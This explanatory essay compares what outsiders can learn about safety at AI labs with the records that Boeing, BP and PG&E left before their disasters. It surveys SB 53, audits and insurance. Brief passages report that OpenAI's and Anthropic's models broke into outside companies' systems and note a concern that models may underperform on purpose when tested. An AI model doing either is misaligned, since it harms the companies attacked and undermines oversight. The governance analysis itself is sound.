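# What outsiders can see of safety trouble at AI labs, compared with Boeing, BP and PG&amp;E

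## Who watches companies from outside, and which records they use

Most people who judge whether a company is safe never see its internal records. Investors, journalists, researchers, customers and the public rely on what the company chooses to publish, what the law makes it publish, and what leaks. They are outsiders because none of them has a right to see the company's files. A regulator that can demand documents is not an outsider, but what it later publishes is often the best material outsiders get.

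Outsiders who care about safety look for warning signs, meaning information available before a serious failure that should make a reader think that failure is more likely. An investigator's report can fully explain a plane crash, but it comes too late to warn the passengers.

Some outsiders study AI companies for reasons other than safety. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the investment-data firm PitchBook, grades them on "business quality", a score that combines revenue quality, capital efficiency, access to computing power, governance and the durability of the company's market position. In July 2026, he gave Anthropic 8.20 out of 10 and OpenAI 4.53 (Rolfes, 2026, *OpenAI*). None of the five components measures safety. Professional investors may read a company's records closely and still miss a danger because they are looking for something else.

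In older industries, many of the best documents are compelled records, which a company must produce by law or regulation even if they make it look bad. These records proved valuable in the cases of Boeing, BP and PG&E. Outsiders watching the AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, have relied much more on volunteered records, which a lab may stop publishing.

### Boeing, BP and PG&E

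In October 2018, a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliner flown by Lion Air crashed into the sea off Indonesia. In March 2019, another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. The two accidents killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software acting on false readings from a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

BP is a British oil and gas company. In March 2005, workers restarting a unit at its refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped through a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. In April 2010, a blowout at a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico destroyed the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP had hired. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the Gulf for 87 days.

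PG&E, the Pacific Gas and Electric Company, supplies gas and electricity to about 16 million people in northern and central California. In September 2010, one of its gas pipelines ruptured under the suburb of San Bruno and killed eight people. Its power lines later started several wildfires. The worst, the Camp Fire of November 2018, killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. PG&E filed for bankruptcy two months later and in 2020 pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter.

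Boeing, BP and PG&E each had a second disaster after the first had drawn outside attention. The second came less than five months later at Boeing and five years later at BP. At PG&E, eight years passed between San Bruno and the Camp Fire. These intervals are useful for studying outside scrutiny because people were already looking hard at each company, so we can examine what they were able to find.

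People study Boeing, BP and PG&E because they failed. Plenty of other companies had similar inspection findings and budget pressures but no catastrophe, and they are rarely studied. So although the three cases are good evidence about which dangers were missing from the records, they are poor evidence about how often an apparent warning sign is a false alarm.

### Four older sources and three newer ones

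Listed companies publish financial statements audited by an independent accounting firm. Investors use them to see where a company's money comes from and where it goes, and a patient reader can sometimes spot cuts in maintenance or engineering spending.

Government inspectors visit refineries, pipelines and factories, write up violations and impose fines, and some of their findings become public. In aviation, manufacturers' own employees do much of the inspecting on the regulator's behalf, an arrangement called delegated inspection.

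Incident statistics come from reports that employers, airlines and pipeline operators must send to government agencies when people are hurt or equipment fails. The agencies publish totals, which outsiders use to compare companies or years.

A utility such as PG&E is a monopoly, so it cannot set its own prices. Every few years, in a proceeding called a rate case, it asks a state commission for permission to collect a certain sum from customers. It supports the request with a detailed spending plan, which consumer groups and others can challenge in public. Neither Boeing nor any AI lab goes through a similar process.

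Resignations are the least formal of the newer sources. Some employees say why they are leaving, while others pointedly don't. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026), for instance, reported that a researcher quit Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly accused both it and OpenAI, a previous employer, of acting irresponsibly.

In a safety framework, a lab says which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches set levels of capability. Model documentation covers what the lab found, and includes system cards and risk reports. A system card is published with a model and describes its tests, known faults and safeguards. In a periodic risk report, the lab argues, with evidence, how much danger its models pose. Labs first published both frameworks and model documentation voluntarily, but recent laws have started to require them.

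### Five questions to ask of any record

These sources differ so much that it helps to put the same questions to each.

1. Does the law compel it? A company can shorten, delay or drop a volunteered record in a bad year, which is exactly when outsiders most want to read it.

2. Does anyone independent check it? Independence comes in degrees. Accounting firms take their fees from the companies they audit, but they also face lawsuits and lose their licences if they sign false accounts. A lab's description of its own test results may have no such person behind it.

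3. Does it come at fixed intervals? When a report is due every March, the company can't wait for a flattering moment, readers can compare this year with last, and a missing report is itself news.

4. Can a reader turn it into a rate? A rate needs a denominator, the amount of activity by which incidents are divided. American workplace statistics use hours: the injury rate is the number of recordable injuries, times 200,000, divided by the hours that employees worked. The 200,000 stands for a hundred people working full-time for a year. A refinery with 12 injuries over 2 million hours therefore has a rate of 1.2, and one with 12 injuries over 400,000 hours has a rate of 6. If a lab discloses a dozen cases of a model misbehaving and leaves out how many times the model ran, a reader can't tell which of those two refineries it resembles.

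5. Does the public see it before harm occurs? Some of the most damning documents about Boeing, BP and PG&E existed for years before the accidents, and came out only because investigators and courts demanded them afterwards.

The five questions are about whether outsiders can rely on a record. A record can be accurate, appear on schedule and do well on all five, but still count the wrong thing. Whether it is relevant to the next disaster has to be argued case by case.

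### Who owns the labs

Ownership matters because a company that sells shares to the public must publish certain records. Until mid-2026, it was roughly true that the specialist AI labs were private and did not have to publish accounts. By December, that was true of only one of the five labs in the table.

| Lab | Owner, December 2026 | Public trading of shares |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Within Alphabet, listed since 2004 |
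| Meta's AI unit | Meta | Within Meta, listed since 2012 |
| xAI | SpaceX | Within SpaceX, listed since 12 June 2026 |
| Anthropic | Its own shareholders | Since 19 November 2026 |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation, Microsoft, employees and other investors | None; confidential draft prospectus filed |

Three of these labs are part of larger companies. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought his AI company, xAI, in February 2026. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion, a fifth of the combined company's value, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). SpaceX then listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 12 June (Popa, 2026, *SpaceX rings the bell on its record Nasdaq debut*) and raised about $75 billion (Ruwitch, 2026, *It's SpaceX's first day on the stock market*). Anyone looking for information about xAI in SpaceX's accounts has to separate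 it from information about rockets and satellites. Readers of Alphabet's and Meta's accounts similarly have to separate AI from search and advertising.

Anthropic is a simpler case, since AI is its whole business. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, according to Anthropic (2026). The public offering raised about $93.5 billion, nearly all of it for the company. Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026) gives $81.3 billion, which matches the sale without the extra shares the underwriting banks had the option to buy. Anthropic also sold $26 billion of stock privately to seven technology companies, among them Microsoft, the chipmaker NVIDIA and Google, a direct competitor. The company has been public for barely two weeks, and most of what its listing has added to the public record so far is the prospectus, the document a company files before selling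 shares to the public.

OpenAI has written a prospectus too, but outsiders can't read it. The company announced in *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), a notice of a few sentences dated 8 June, that it had sent a draft to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator. S-1 is the official US name for the prospectus. OpenAI had not settled on a date, explaining that there were "things we want to do that are likely easier as a private company". The regulator reviews the draft in private. Rolfes points out that the company must publish it at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, so the public may have very little time to read it.

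The expected listing date has since slipped. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a 2026 listing in the September interview that Ma reported. *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said on 4 November that he believed the company would be ready in 2027. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report of 1 December that OpenAI now plans to list in the first half of 2027. The same report said OpenAI was struggling to complete a private funding round, with about $11 billion secured and the target already cut from $30 billion to as much as $20 billion.

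Altman told *Fortune* in September that OpenAI was holding off on listing because, given everything happening with safety, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". Rolfes had concluded in July that OpenAI was waiting because it couldn't yet get the valuation it wanted. By that account, just after SpaceX's shares had fallen by about a third from their peak, advisers gave management a choice between listing in 2026 at less than $1 trillion and waiting until 2027 to seek the full $1 trillion, and management chose to wait.

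Both explanations may be true. The dates somewhat support Rolfes's explanation, since reports of a likely delay appeared in June, eleven weeks before Altman gave safety as the reason. But Rolfes relied on press reports with unnamed sources, and concedes that such sources "earn a discount". No public document settles the question, as is usual for outsiders studying a private company, even one this famous.

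The public similarly had no right to see OpenAI's audited accounts. Rolfes puts the company's operating loss for 2025 at close to $21 billion, based on leaked figures from those accounts.

### Which AI laws cover them

Securities law applies to a lab because it has shareholders, while a newer group of laws applies because of the models a company builds, whether or not it is publicly listed.

California was the first American state to pass a law of this kind. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties apply to those that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including affiliates. Rolfes puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.1 billion, about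 26 times that threshold.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Amendments in 2026 brought its coverage close to that of California's SB 53, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has since adopted SB 315. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the New York and Illinois laws as similar frameworks inspired by SB 53.

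The European Union's AI Act is broader and older than California's law. It entered into force in August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots and AI agents, have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce those rules a year later. The rules cover any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Companies have extra duties for models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

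According to Ziosi, California still has to decide which companies SB 53 should apply to as it puts the law into practice. Labs often don't disclose how much computing they used to train a model, so outsiders may be unable to confirm that a developer has passed the law's computing threshold. The law's heaviest duties also depend on revenue. Safe Superintelligence, a private lab that Rolfes lists at a valuation of $32 billion, had no revenue as of July 2026. No matter how powerful a model it trained, those duties would not apply to it until the year after its revenue passed $500 million.

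## Three views of what outsiders need to see

People who think laws like SB 53 leave gaps disagree about how to fill them. Some want outside experts to have a legal right to check the labs, as inspectors check refineries. Others want the labs to publish more, with limited checking by government, until researchers understand the dangers better. A third group doubts that the older industries' records gave much warning, and expects similar records for AI labs to give false comfort.

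### The case for compulsory outside checks

An AI lab knows more than anyone else about what its models can do, and it profits from releasing them quickly. Supporters of compulsory checks conclude that a lab's account of its own safety will be unreliable even when its staff mean well.

Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI for seven years, made the fullest version of this argument with 47 co-authors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons to distrust self-assessment. Close-knit teams tend to keep doubts to themselves and explain warnings away, so a lab can miss a danger without acting in bad faith. A lab in a hurry to release a model may also press its safety staff to narrow their tests or sign off early. Outsiders can help with both problems. British and American government testers, for instance, have found faults that developers fixed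 before release.

Brundage and colleagues want third-party audits, in which an organisation outside both the company and the government examines non-public information and publishes its conclusions. They argue that making labs publish more would not be enough, because some details would help criminals and should stay secret, while others mean little to anyone but an expert. They also expect public information to become less useful over time, because labs may keep their most dangerous models for internal use and a model may learn to do badly on purpose when tested.

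There is also a market argument. A careless lab can make the same claims as a careful one without paying for the safety work. If buyers can't tell the two apart, the careful lab is at a disadvantage.

*Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Brundage on how the labs handle outside testing: "They kind of write their own rules." Brundage had just founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which campaigns for audits but doesn't carry them out. Some of its funders have a stake in the outcome. The AI Underwriting Company sells insurance against AI risks, and Fathom, a nonprofit, has written model legislation for licensed private verifiers.

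*Frontier AI Auditing* relies mostly on incentives, such as government purchasing rules and pressure from insurers, to get labs to accept audits. California's Government Operations Agency would make outside checks mandatory. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the agency's November recommendations. The state would set minimum safety standards, and independent organisations would test models during training, development and deployment. In an emergency, the state could order a company to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom compared leaving regulation to the companies with "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse".

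The legislature would have to turn most of these recommendations into law. Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to start in January. The Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026) quotes his argument that "the companies building this technology do not get to grade their own safety." It also includes AVERI's praise for a proposal to apply the law to any developer that spends heavily on research, whatever its revenue, which could cover a lab such as Safe Superintelligence. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, noted that the agency had left open who would choose and pay the verifiers.

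*AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) compares AI labs directly with older industries. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, and Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University who later advised on California's recommendations. They wrote it after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems, and argued that the public knew only because the labs "chose to tell us". They pointed out that Boeing doesn't decide alone whether a plane is ready to fly, drug companies can't approve their own trial results, and listed companies can't give their own accounts a clean audit.

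OpenAI and Anthropic have each proposed a form of outside testing, and Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares their plans with a draft bill in Congress. OpenAI would let each developer hire its own auditor, and a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would set only the audit method. Anthropic and the bill's drafters would have the center set the safety outcomes. Fathom considers OpenAI's version the weakest because a standard for measuring safety doesn't determine how much safety is enough.

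### The case for disclosure while the evidence is thin

SB 53 followed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Critics had attacked SB 1047 for creating new liability for harm caused by AI and for requiring developers to build in a way to shut their models down. After the veto, Newsom asked three prominent academics how the state should proceed.

The resulting study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out in June 2025. It took no position on any bill, but described the scientific foundations of AI as immature and recommended "evidence-generating policy", meaning rules that produce information to guide later rules. If legislators require a particular safety test before anyone has shown that it works, companies may spend years passing a bad test.

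Ziosi and twelve co-writers developed the argument in the Carnegie study of November 2026. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, because AI changes so fast, while one that waits for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. They propose that governments act early to get information and set detailed requirements later, an approach supporters call "trust but verify". Companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies verify their claims.

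*California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) explains how SB 53 puts the idea into practice. A large developer must publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks, roughly those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The company chooses its own methods but is then legally bound to follow them. If it changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must also send the state periodic assessments of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally.

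Supporters of this approach also worry about cost. Small developers can't spread the expense of compliance over billions of dollars in revenue, which is one reason for SB 53's thresholds. Before passing the bill, legislators removed a requirement for third-party audits and narrowed the set of incidents that companies must report. Singer and Phillips-Robins acknowledge that the narrower duty costs companies less but may leave governments with less information to prevent future harm. On the other side, Brundage and colleagues accept that audits will always cost something and that deeper ones cost more.

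Another worry is that heavy duties will discourage companies from looking for problems, leaving them with less to report. If every discovery could bring a fine, a lawsuit or a shutdown order, managers have a reason to test less or to hand the investigation to lawyers. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes this happening after cyberattacks, when lawyers supplied by insurers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

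American aviation has long tried to avoid that problem by letting pilots report their own mistakes to a confidential programme run by NASA. The regulator also generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. Anthropic's disclosure in 2026 is a possible example from AI. According to Freedman and Hadfield, the company discovered that its models had broken into three outside companies only when it reviewed its records after OpenAI's announcement. A lab that expected punishment might not have reviewed them.

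Trout's own remedy for the lawyers' secrecy is compulsory disclosure, which would give companies less chance to hide bad news, and Trout calls SB 53 a step in the right direction. So the worry about discouraging companies from looking for problems is strongest against penalties for having a problem, and much weaker against penalties for hiding one.

Critics reply that SB 53 does too little to "verify." *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), points out that the law has no systematic way to check whether companies comply. Enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is about what OpenAI took in every 40 minutes in 2025, based on Rolfes's revenue figure.

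Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers don't claim that SB 53 is sufficient. They want California to strengthen its capacity to test models and to collect more information about serious incidents. Among these writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the 2025 study, has since moved to Anthropic, and Michael Chen has moved to the California office that receives companies' reports under SB 53. Readers should know about both moves, though they don't determine whether the reasoning is sound.

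Governor Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047, has shifted too. In September 2026 he signed a law to certify independent verifiers, according to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), and two months later he was presenting plans to make such checks mandatory. Supporters of starting with disclosure can say their plan is working, since the state tightened its rules after evidence of danger emerged. Freedman and Hadfield would answer that companies volunteered the most important evidence and might not do so next time.

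### The case that the old records were poor detectors

Both camps assume that a well-run system of checks will find danger. Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, questioned that assumption in *The Audit Society* (1997), a study of how auditing spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much else.

Power argued that auditors can rarely afford to inspect an organisation's actual work in detail, so they check its system for controlling that work, a practice he called the "control of control". In his account, the organisation then learns to produce what auditors can check, such as written procedures and signatures. Sometimes the paperwork gradually stops matching the work it is supposed to describe. In other cases, people change the work to suit the paperwork, whether or not that improves it. The public gets a short opinion that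 is reassuring but reveals little of what the auditor saw.

Another part of the argument is that auditing grows after its failures as well as its successes. When an audited organisation collapses, people tend to blame the auditor and demand stricter auditing. They seldom ask whether auditing could have caught the problem at all.

An auditor of an AI lab could make the same mistake. The auditor could confirm that the lab kept its word by running every test in its safety framework, without showing whether those tests could catch a dangerous model. However, *The Audit Society* only gives reasons to doubt that audits work. It doesn't show that they fail, because Power interpreted cases and didn't compare accident rates at audited and unaudited companies.

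The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins came to a similar concern by studying industrial accidents. In *Failure to Learn* (2008), about Texas City, he argued that BP had concentrated on everyday injuries, whose rate is a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. *Disastrous Decisions* (2012) gives an example from the Deepwater Horizon. On the day of the blowout, senior managers from BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, were touring the rig, partly to congratulate the crew on its injury record. They paid attention to hazards such as slips and falls while the crew was misreading a test of whether the well was sealed.

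Those managers had more access than any outsider could hope for, but they were looking for the wrong kind of danger. Hopkins favoured better measures of process safety (the prevention of fires, explosions and major releases) and expert regulators who would challenge what companies told them. Sceptics of the old records can cite Hopkins's diagnosis, but the remedy is closer to what supporters of compulsory checks want.

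Boeing is another example for the sceptics. Freedman and Hadfield are right that the company didn't have the final say on its aircraft, but because inspection was delegated, Boeing employed many of the people who checked them.

Bad checks may even do harm. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". It cites a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change what employers did. A pilot scheme in Connecticut will let approved verifiers issue certificates that partly protect companies from liability. If a lax verifier issued one, victims could find it harder to win compensation for harm the verifier had missed.

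The law professor Gabriel Weil expects verifiers to be lax when their clients choose them. In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026; first published in AI Frontiers, republished by the Institute for Law & AI), Weil objects that labs would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them, so a strict verifier could lose business to a lenient one. Weil applies this objection to the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress that would require the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers. Freedman and Hadfield support the bill.

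Brundage and colleagues share some of this concern. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before taking jobs at labs they have audited. They also call for urgent work on other ways of paying for audits. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests a shared fund that would choose and pay the assessors, so that no lab could reward a friendly assessor. It cites the collapse of the energy company Enron as a warning about such financial ties.

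### Insurers instead of auditors

Weil prefers compulsory liability insurance. An insurer has to estimate how much harm a lab might cause and, unlike a verifier, loses its own money if the estimate is too low.

Trout explains that an insurer could change a lab's behaviour by requiring it to meet a safety standard before providing cover. The insurer can also inspect the lab, charge less for better precautions, and refuse to pay claims if the lab breaks the terms of the policy. Even crude pricing may help, because premiums that rise with the scale of a lab's activity make it pay now for damage it might cause later. Without insurance, a lab that caused more damage than it could pay for would go bankrupt and leave victims or taxpayers to cover the rest.

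The nuclear industry is Trout's best precedent. In the 1970s, insurers estimated that a reactor would have a serious incident about once every 400 years of operation. A government report put the figure at once every 20,000 years. A country with 100 reactors would therefore expect an incident every four years by the insurers' estimate, but every 200 years by the report's. Only the insurers' estimate turned out to be within an order of magnitude of the actual rate.

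Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, to whom Trout was replying, are less hopeful. They argue that insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in ways that make companies safer. Insurance can also make a company more reckless, since someone else pays for its mistakes. Trout accepts this danger but thinks insurance can still help where companies already had too little reason to be careful, and that the race between AI labs puts them in that category.

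Insurers also lack information they need. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says that insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers never built a way to verify customers' precautions. The customers in the paper are mostly businesses that use AI, but an insurer assessing a lab would face a similar problem and might end up needing the auditors that Weil hoped to replace.

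Catastrophes are even harder to insure. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, many limited their terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Trout says that OpenAI and Anthropic already can't buy enough insurance, and expects the largest companies to insure themselves through their own subsidiaries, which would provide no independent check. Trout would prefer a mutual, a nonprofit insurer that the labs own together. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) also proposes a mutual, which would enforce standards, review incidents and pay for shared safety research. Trout and Dattani both work for the AI Underwriting Company, although Trout did the research before joining.

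None of this would automatically tell the public anything, because an insurer's inspection report is normally private. If a law required labs to publish their premiums, a sudden increase could be a useful warning sign, and so could an insurer's refusal to renew a policy. Without such a law, outsiders would be trusting the insurer instead of the lab.

### Where the views part

The three camps share members. Weil, Trout, Rajiv Dattani and Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the 2025 California study, all co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*. Signing the paper didn't mean endorsing every claim in it, but people who sign the same proposal probably don't have opposed values. Much of their disagreement is about facts, and evidence could settle some of it.

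The best evidence that the older records warned anyone would be documents about Boeing, BP and PG&E that the public could read before each company's second disaster and that pointed to the danger that caused it. If there were many, sceptics such as Power would have to concede part of their argument. If the useful warnings stayed inside the companies, or the public ones concerned other hazards, supporters of compulsory checks would need a better argument than the example of older industries. They could still argue that inspections prevent accidents that nobody then hears about. To support that, they would need to compare accident rates before and after an industry became subject to inspection, or between similar companies with and without it.

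It's also uncertain whether anyone can build comparable records for AI. An inspector can compare a refinery's relief valve with an engineering standard, but AI has few standards as settled as that. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that independent auditors may struggle because the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues concede that the most demanding audits they propose aren't yet feasible, and the labs can outbid auditors for the few people with the right skills.

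A trial could help, with two teams independently auditing the same lab after it had planted some faults for them to find. If both teams found most of the faults and reached similar conclusions, it would be harder to argue that detailed requirements are premature. If they missed the faults despite full access, supporters of compulsory audits should slow down, and Power's worry about false comfort would look justified.

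Whether voluntary disclosure can replace compelled records depends on what the labs leave out. Researchers can compare what a lab published with what later emerged through lawsuits, government investigations or the companies its models attacked. Small differences would support relying on voluntary disclosure for longer. The case for requiring records would be much stronger if labs had repeatedly known about serious problems and kept quiet.

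A lab may also fail to report an incident because it doesn't know about it. Anthropic's models broke into three companies months before Anthropic noticed, so even a strict duty to report known incidents would have produced no report of the break-ins during that time. If most important omissions are of this kind, supporters of disclosure will have to explain who else would look for incidents. Supporters of audits or insurance will have to show that an auditor or insurer would have noticed sooner.

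## Company accounts: whether audited figures show safety being cut

Freedman and Hadfield presented the financial audit as a model for AI. Company accounts are subject to stricter rules, and heavier penalties for lying, than most of the records outsiders use. A company that spends less on safety must record the lower cost somewhere in its accounts, but a reader may not be able to find it.

### What an auditor checks

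Managers prepare the accounts, and an independent accounting firm tests them. The firm confirms bank balances with the banks, traces samples of payments to invoices and contracts, and counts stock. It also challenges managers' estimates, such as the cost of finishing a half-built project. At most large American listed companies, the auditor also tests the internal controls meant to catch errors. A clean opinion means the auditor has "reasonable assurance" that the accounts follow the rules and contain no material misstatement.

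Materiality is the size or importance at which an item must be shown to investors. The US Supreme Court held in 1976 that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important. Auditors need a more practical test, so they usually start with a dollar amount, commonly 5% of pre-tax profit or, for a loss-making company, 0.5% to 1% of revenue or total costs.

Auditors check whether a company recorded its spending correctly, not whether it spent enough. If an airline halves its maintenance budget and reports the lower figure accurately, the auditor has nothing to correct. Auditors also read the rest of the annual report for contradictions with the accounts, but they don't verify what managers write there about safety or competition.

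Accounts also group costs by department, so safety spending is split among several categories. The salary of an engineer who analyses how a new design might fail counts as research and development. A factory inspector's pay is a production cost, and a lawyer who deals with the safety regulator is an administrative one. No American accounting rule requires a company to add the three together.

### Boeing's accounts between the crashes

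Boeing published its 2018 annual report in February 2019, after the Lion Air crash and about a month before the Ethiopian Airlines crash. The report is a fair test of what an outsider could have learned from accounts before the second crash.

The report showed that Boeing's revenue had passed $100 billion for the first time. The company had spent $9 billion buying back its own shares and nearly $4 billion on dividends, together about four times its research and development spending. Its debt had risen from $11.1 billion to $13.8 billion. A critic could have argued from these figures that Boeing was putting shareholders ahead of engineering, as several did after the second crash. But many companies buy back shares on that scale without having fatal accidents, so the figures alone were a weak warning sign.

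Boeing's research spending rose slightly, from $3.18 billion in 2017 to $3.27 billion in 2018. It was much higher in 2016, at $4.63 billion, mostly because Boeing decided that year that it couldn't sell two early 787 test aircraft and moved about $1.2 billion of their cost from inventory into research. A reader who compared only the 2016 and 2017 totals could mistake this accounting difference for a large cut in engineering.

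Production costs are even harder to interpret because Boeing uses programme accounting. Early aircraft of a new type cost far more to build than later ones because workers are still learning. Boeing therefore estimates the cost and revenue of a whole block of aircraft, including many it hasn't yet sold, and records the cost of each delivery at the block's average rate.

Suppose a manufacturer expects to sell 400 aircraft at $100 million each and to spend $32 billion building them. Costs are 80% of revenue, so it records a cost of $80 million for each aircraft it delivers. If an early one actually costs $120 million, it records the extra $40 million as inventory on its balance sheet, expecting later aircraft that cost less to build to offset it. By the end of 2015, Boeing had deferred about $28.5 billion of such costs on the 787. It was spreading them over 1,300 aircraft, of which it had delivered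 363.

Suppose the manufacturer has 300 aircraft left to deliver and saves $60 million this year by cutting factory inspections. Programme accounting spreads the saving over all 300, at $200,000 each. If the company delivers 50 this year, its reported costs fall by only $10 million. The cash flow statement includes the full $60 million this year, but mixes it with every other payment the company made.

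So the method can hide a cut in safety spending in the year it happens. It would also hide spending on a new safety programme, so it is a poor basis for praising or blaming a company. Investors accept it because it gives them a steadier view of whether an aircraft type will eventually make money.

Boeing's accounts probably wouldn't have shown the fault in the 737 MAX as a cut, because the cost of designing the plane's flight-control software was included in overall research and development spending. The commercial pressure came from a contract. According to the congressional committee that investigated the crashes, Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. That gave Boeing a reason to play down the new software, and outsiders learned of the discount from the investigation.

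Boeing's accounts became much more revealing after the regulator grounded the MAX. For 2019, Boeing recorded $8.3 billion for compensating airlines and raised its estimate of 737 production costs by $6.3 billion. Its debt doubled to $27.3 billion. Investors could now see what the failure had cost, but the figures came several months too late to help passengers decide whether to fly on the plane.

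The evidence of cuts is clearer at BP. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the Texas City explosion, found that BP had told its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25% after it merged with the oil company Amoco in 1998. Managers asked for another 25% shortly before the explosion. These cuts were very large for the refinery, but BP's revenue in 2004 was more than $280 billion, and readers of the group's accounts could not pick out maintenance spending at one site. PG&E's customers could learn more about its maintenance spending from its rate cases.

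### Earnings pressure and injuries

Accounts might still help indirectly, by identifying companies under financial strain. Stock analysts forecast a company's quarterly profit, and its share price can fall sharply if it misses the forecast by even a cent per share. A manager who is about to miss can delay training, cancel repairs or ask people to work faster.

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, looked for signs of this in American injury records. They matched the federal workplace-safety agency's data on individual workplaces from 2002 to 2011 with the owners' financial results, which gave them 35,350 yearly observations from 868 companies. They then compared companies that had met or just beaten the forecast with those that had missed it or beaten it comfortably.

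About one worker in 24 was injured at companies that narrowly met earnings expectations, compared with one in 27 at other companies, according to the trade publication OHS Insider. The difference is roughly one extra injury for every 216 workers. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), the researchers' own summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, puts the difference at about 12%.

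At companies that just met forecasts, injuries were higher where managers had cut discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision, and where each employee was producing more. These two factors probably help explain the link between just meeting forecasts and higher injuries. The link was weaker where injuries were more expensive or harder to ignore, as in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at companies with many government contracts.

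The study doesn't prove that trying to meet a forecast causes injuries, because the researchers couldn't assign forecasts at random, and companies that just beat their forecasts may differ in other ways. The findings are also hard to apply to the three companies here. Caskey and Ozel left regulated industries out of the sample, Boeing has strong unions and large government contracts, and everyday injuries were a poor guide to explosions at BP.

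Attention from investors may also do some good. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, a study in *Management Science*, found lower injury rates at companies that more analysts followed. Managers at those companies were also more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors. Analysts may watch a company closely enough to discourage carelessness in general, while their forecasts tempt managers to cut corners in the few quarters when those forecasts are hard to meet.

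Among the labs, the quarters most worth examining are those in which a listed company only just meets its forecast. Anthropic has not yet reported a full quarter as a listed company, and OpenAI doesn't have to report quarterly results.

### Mine safety has its own line

In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Its owner, Massey Energy, was a listed company with a long record of violations. Three months later, Congress put a mine-safety clause into the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mostly about banks.

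Companies that own mines must now report injuries and safety citations in their annual and quarterly filings, as Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* explains. For each mine, they include serious violations, orders to withdraw workers from imminent danger, and the dollar value of proposed fines, according to ISHN, a workplace-safety magazine. Companies must also file a separate notice to investors within four business days of receiving an imminent-danger order.

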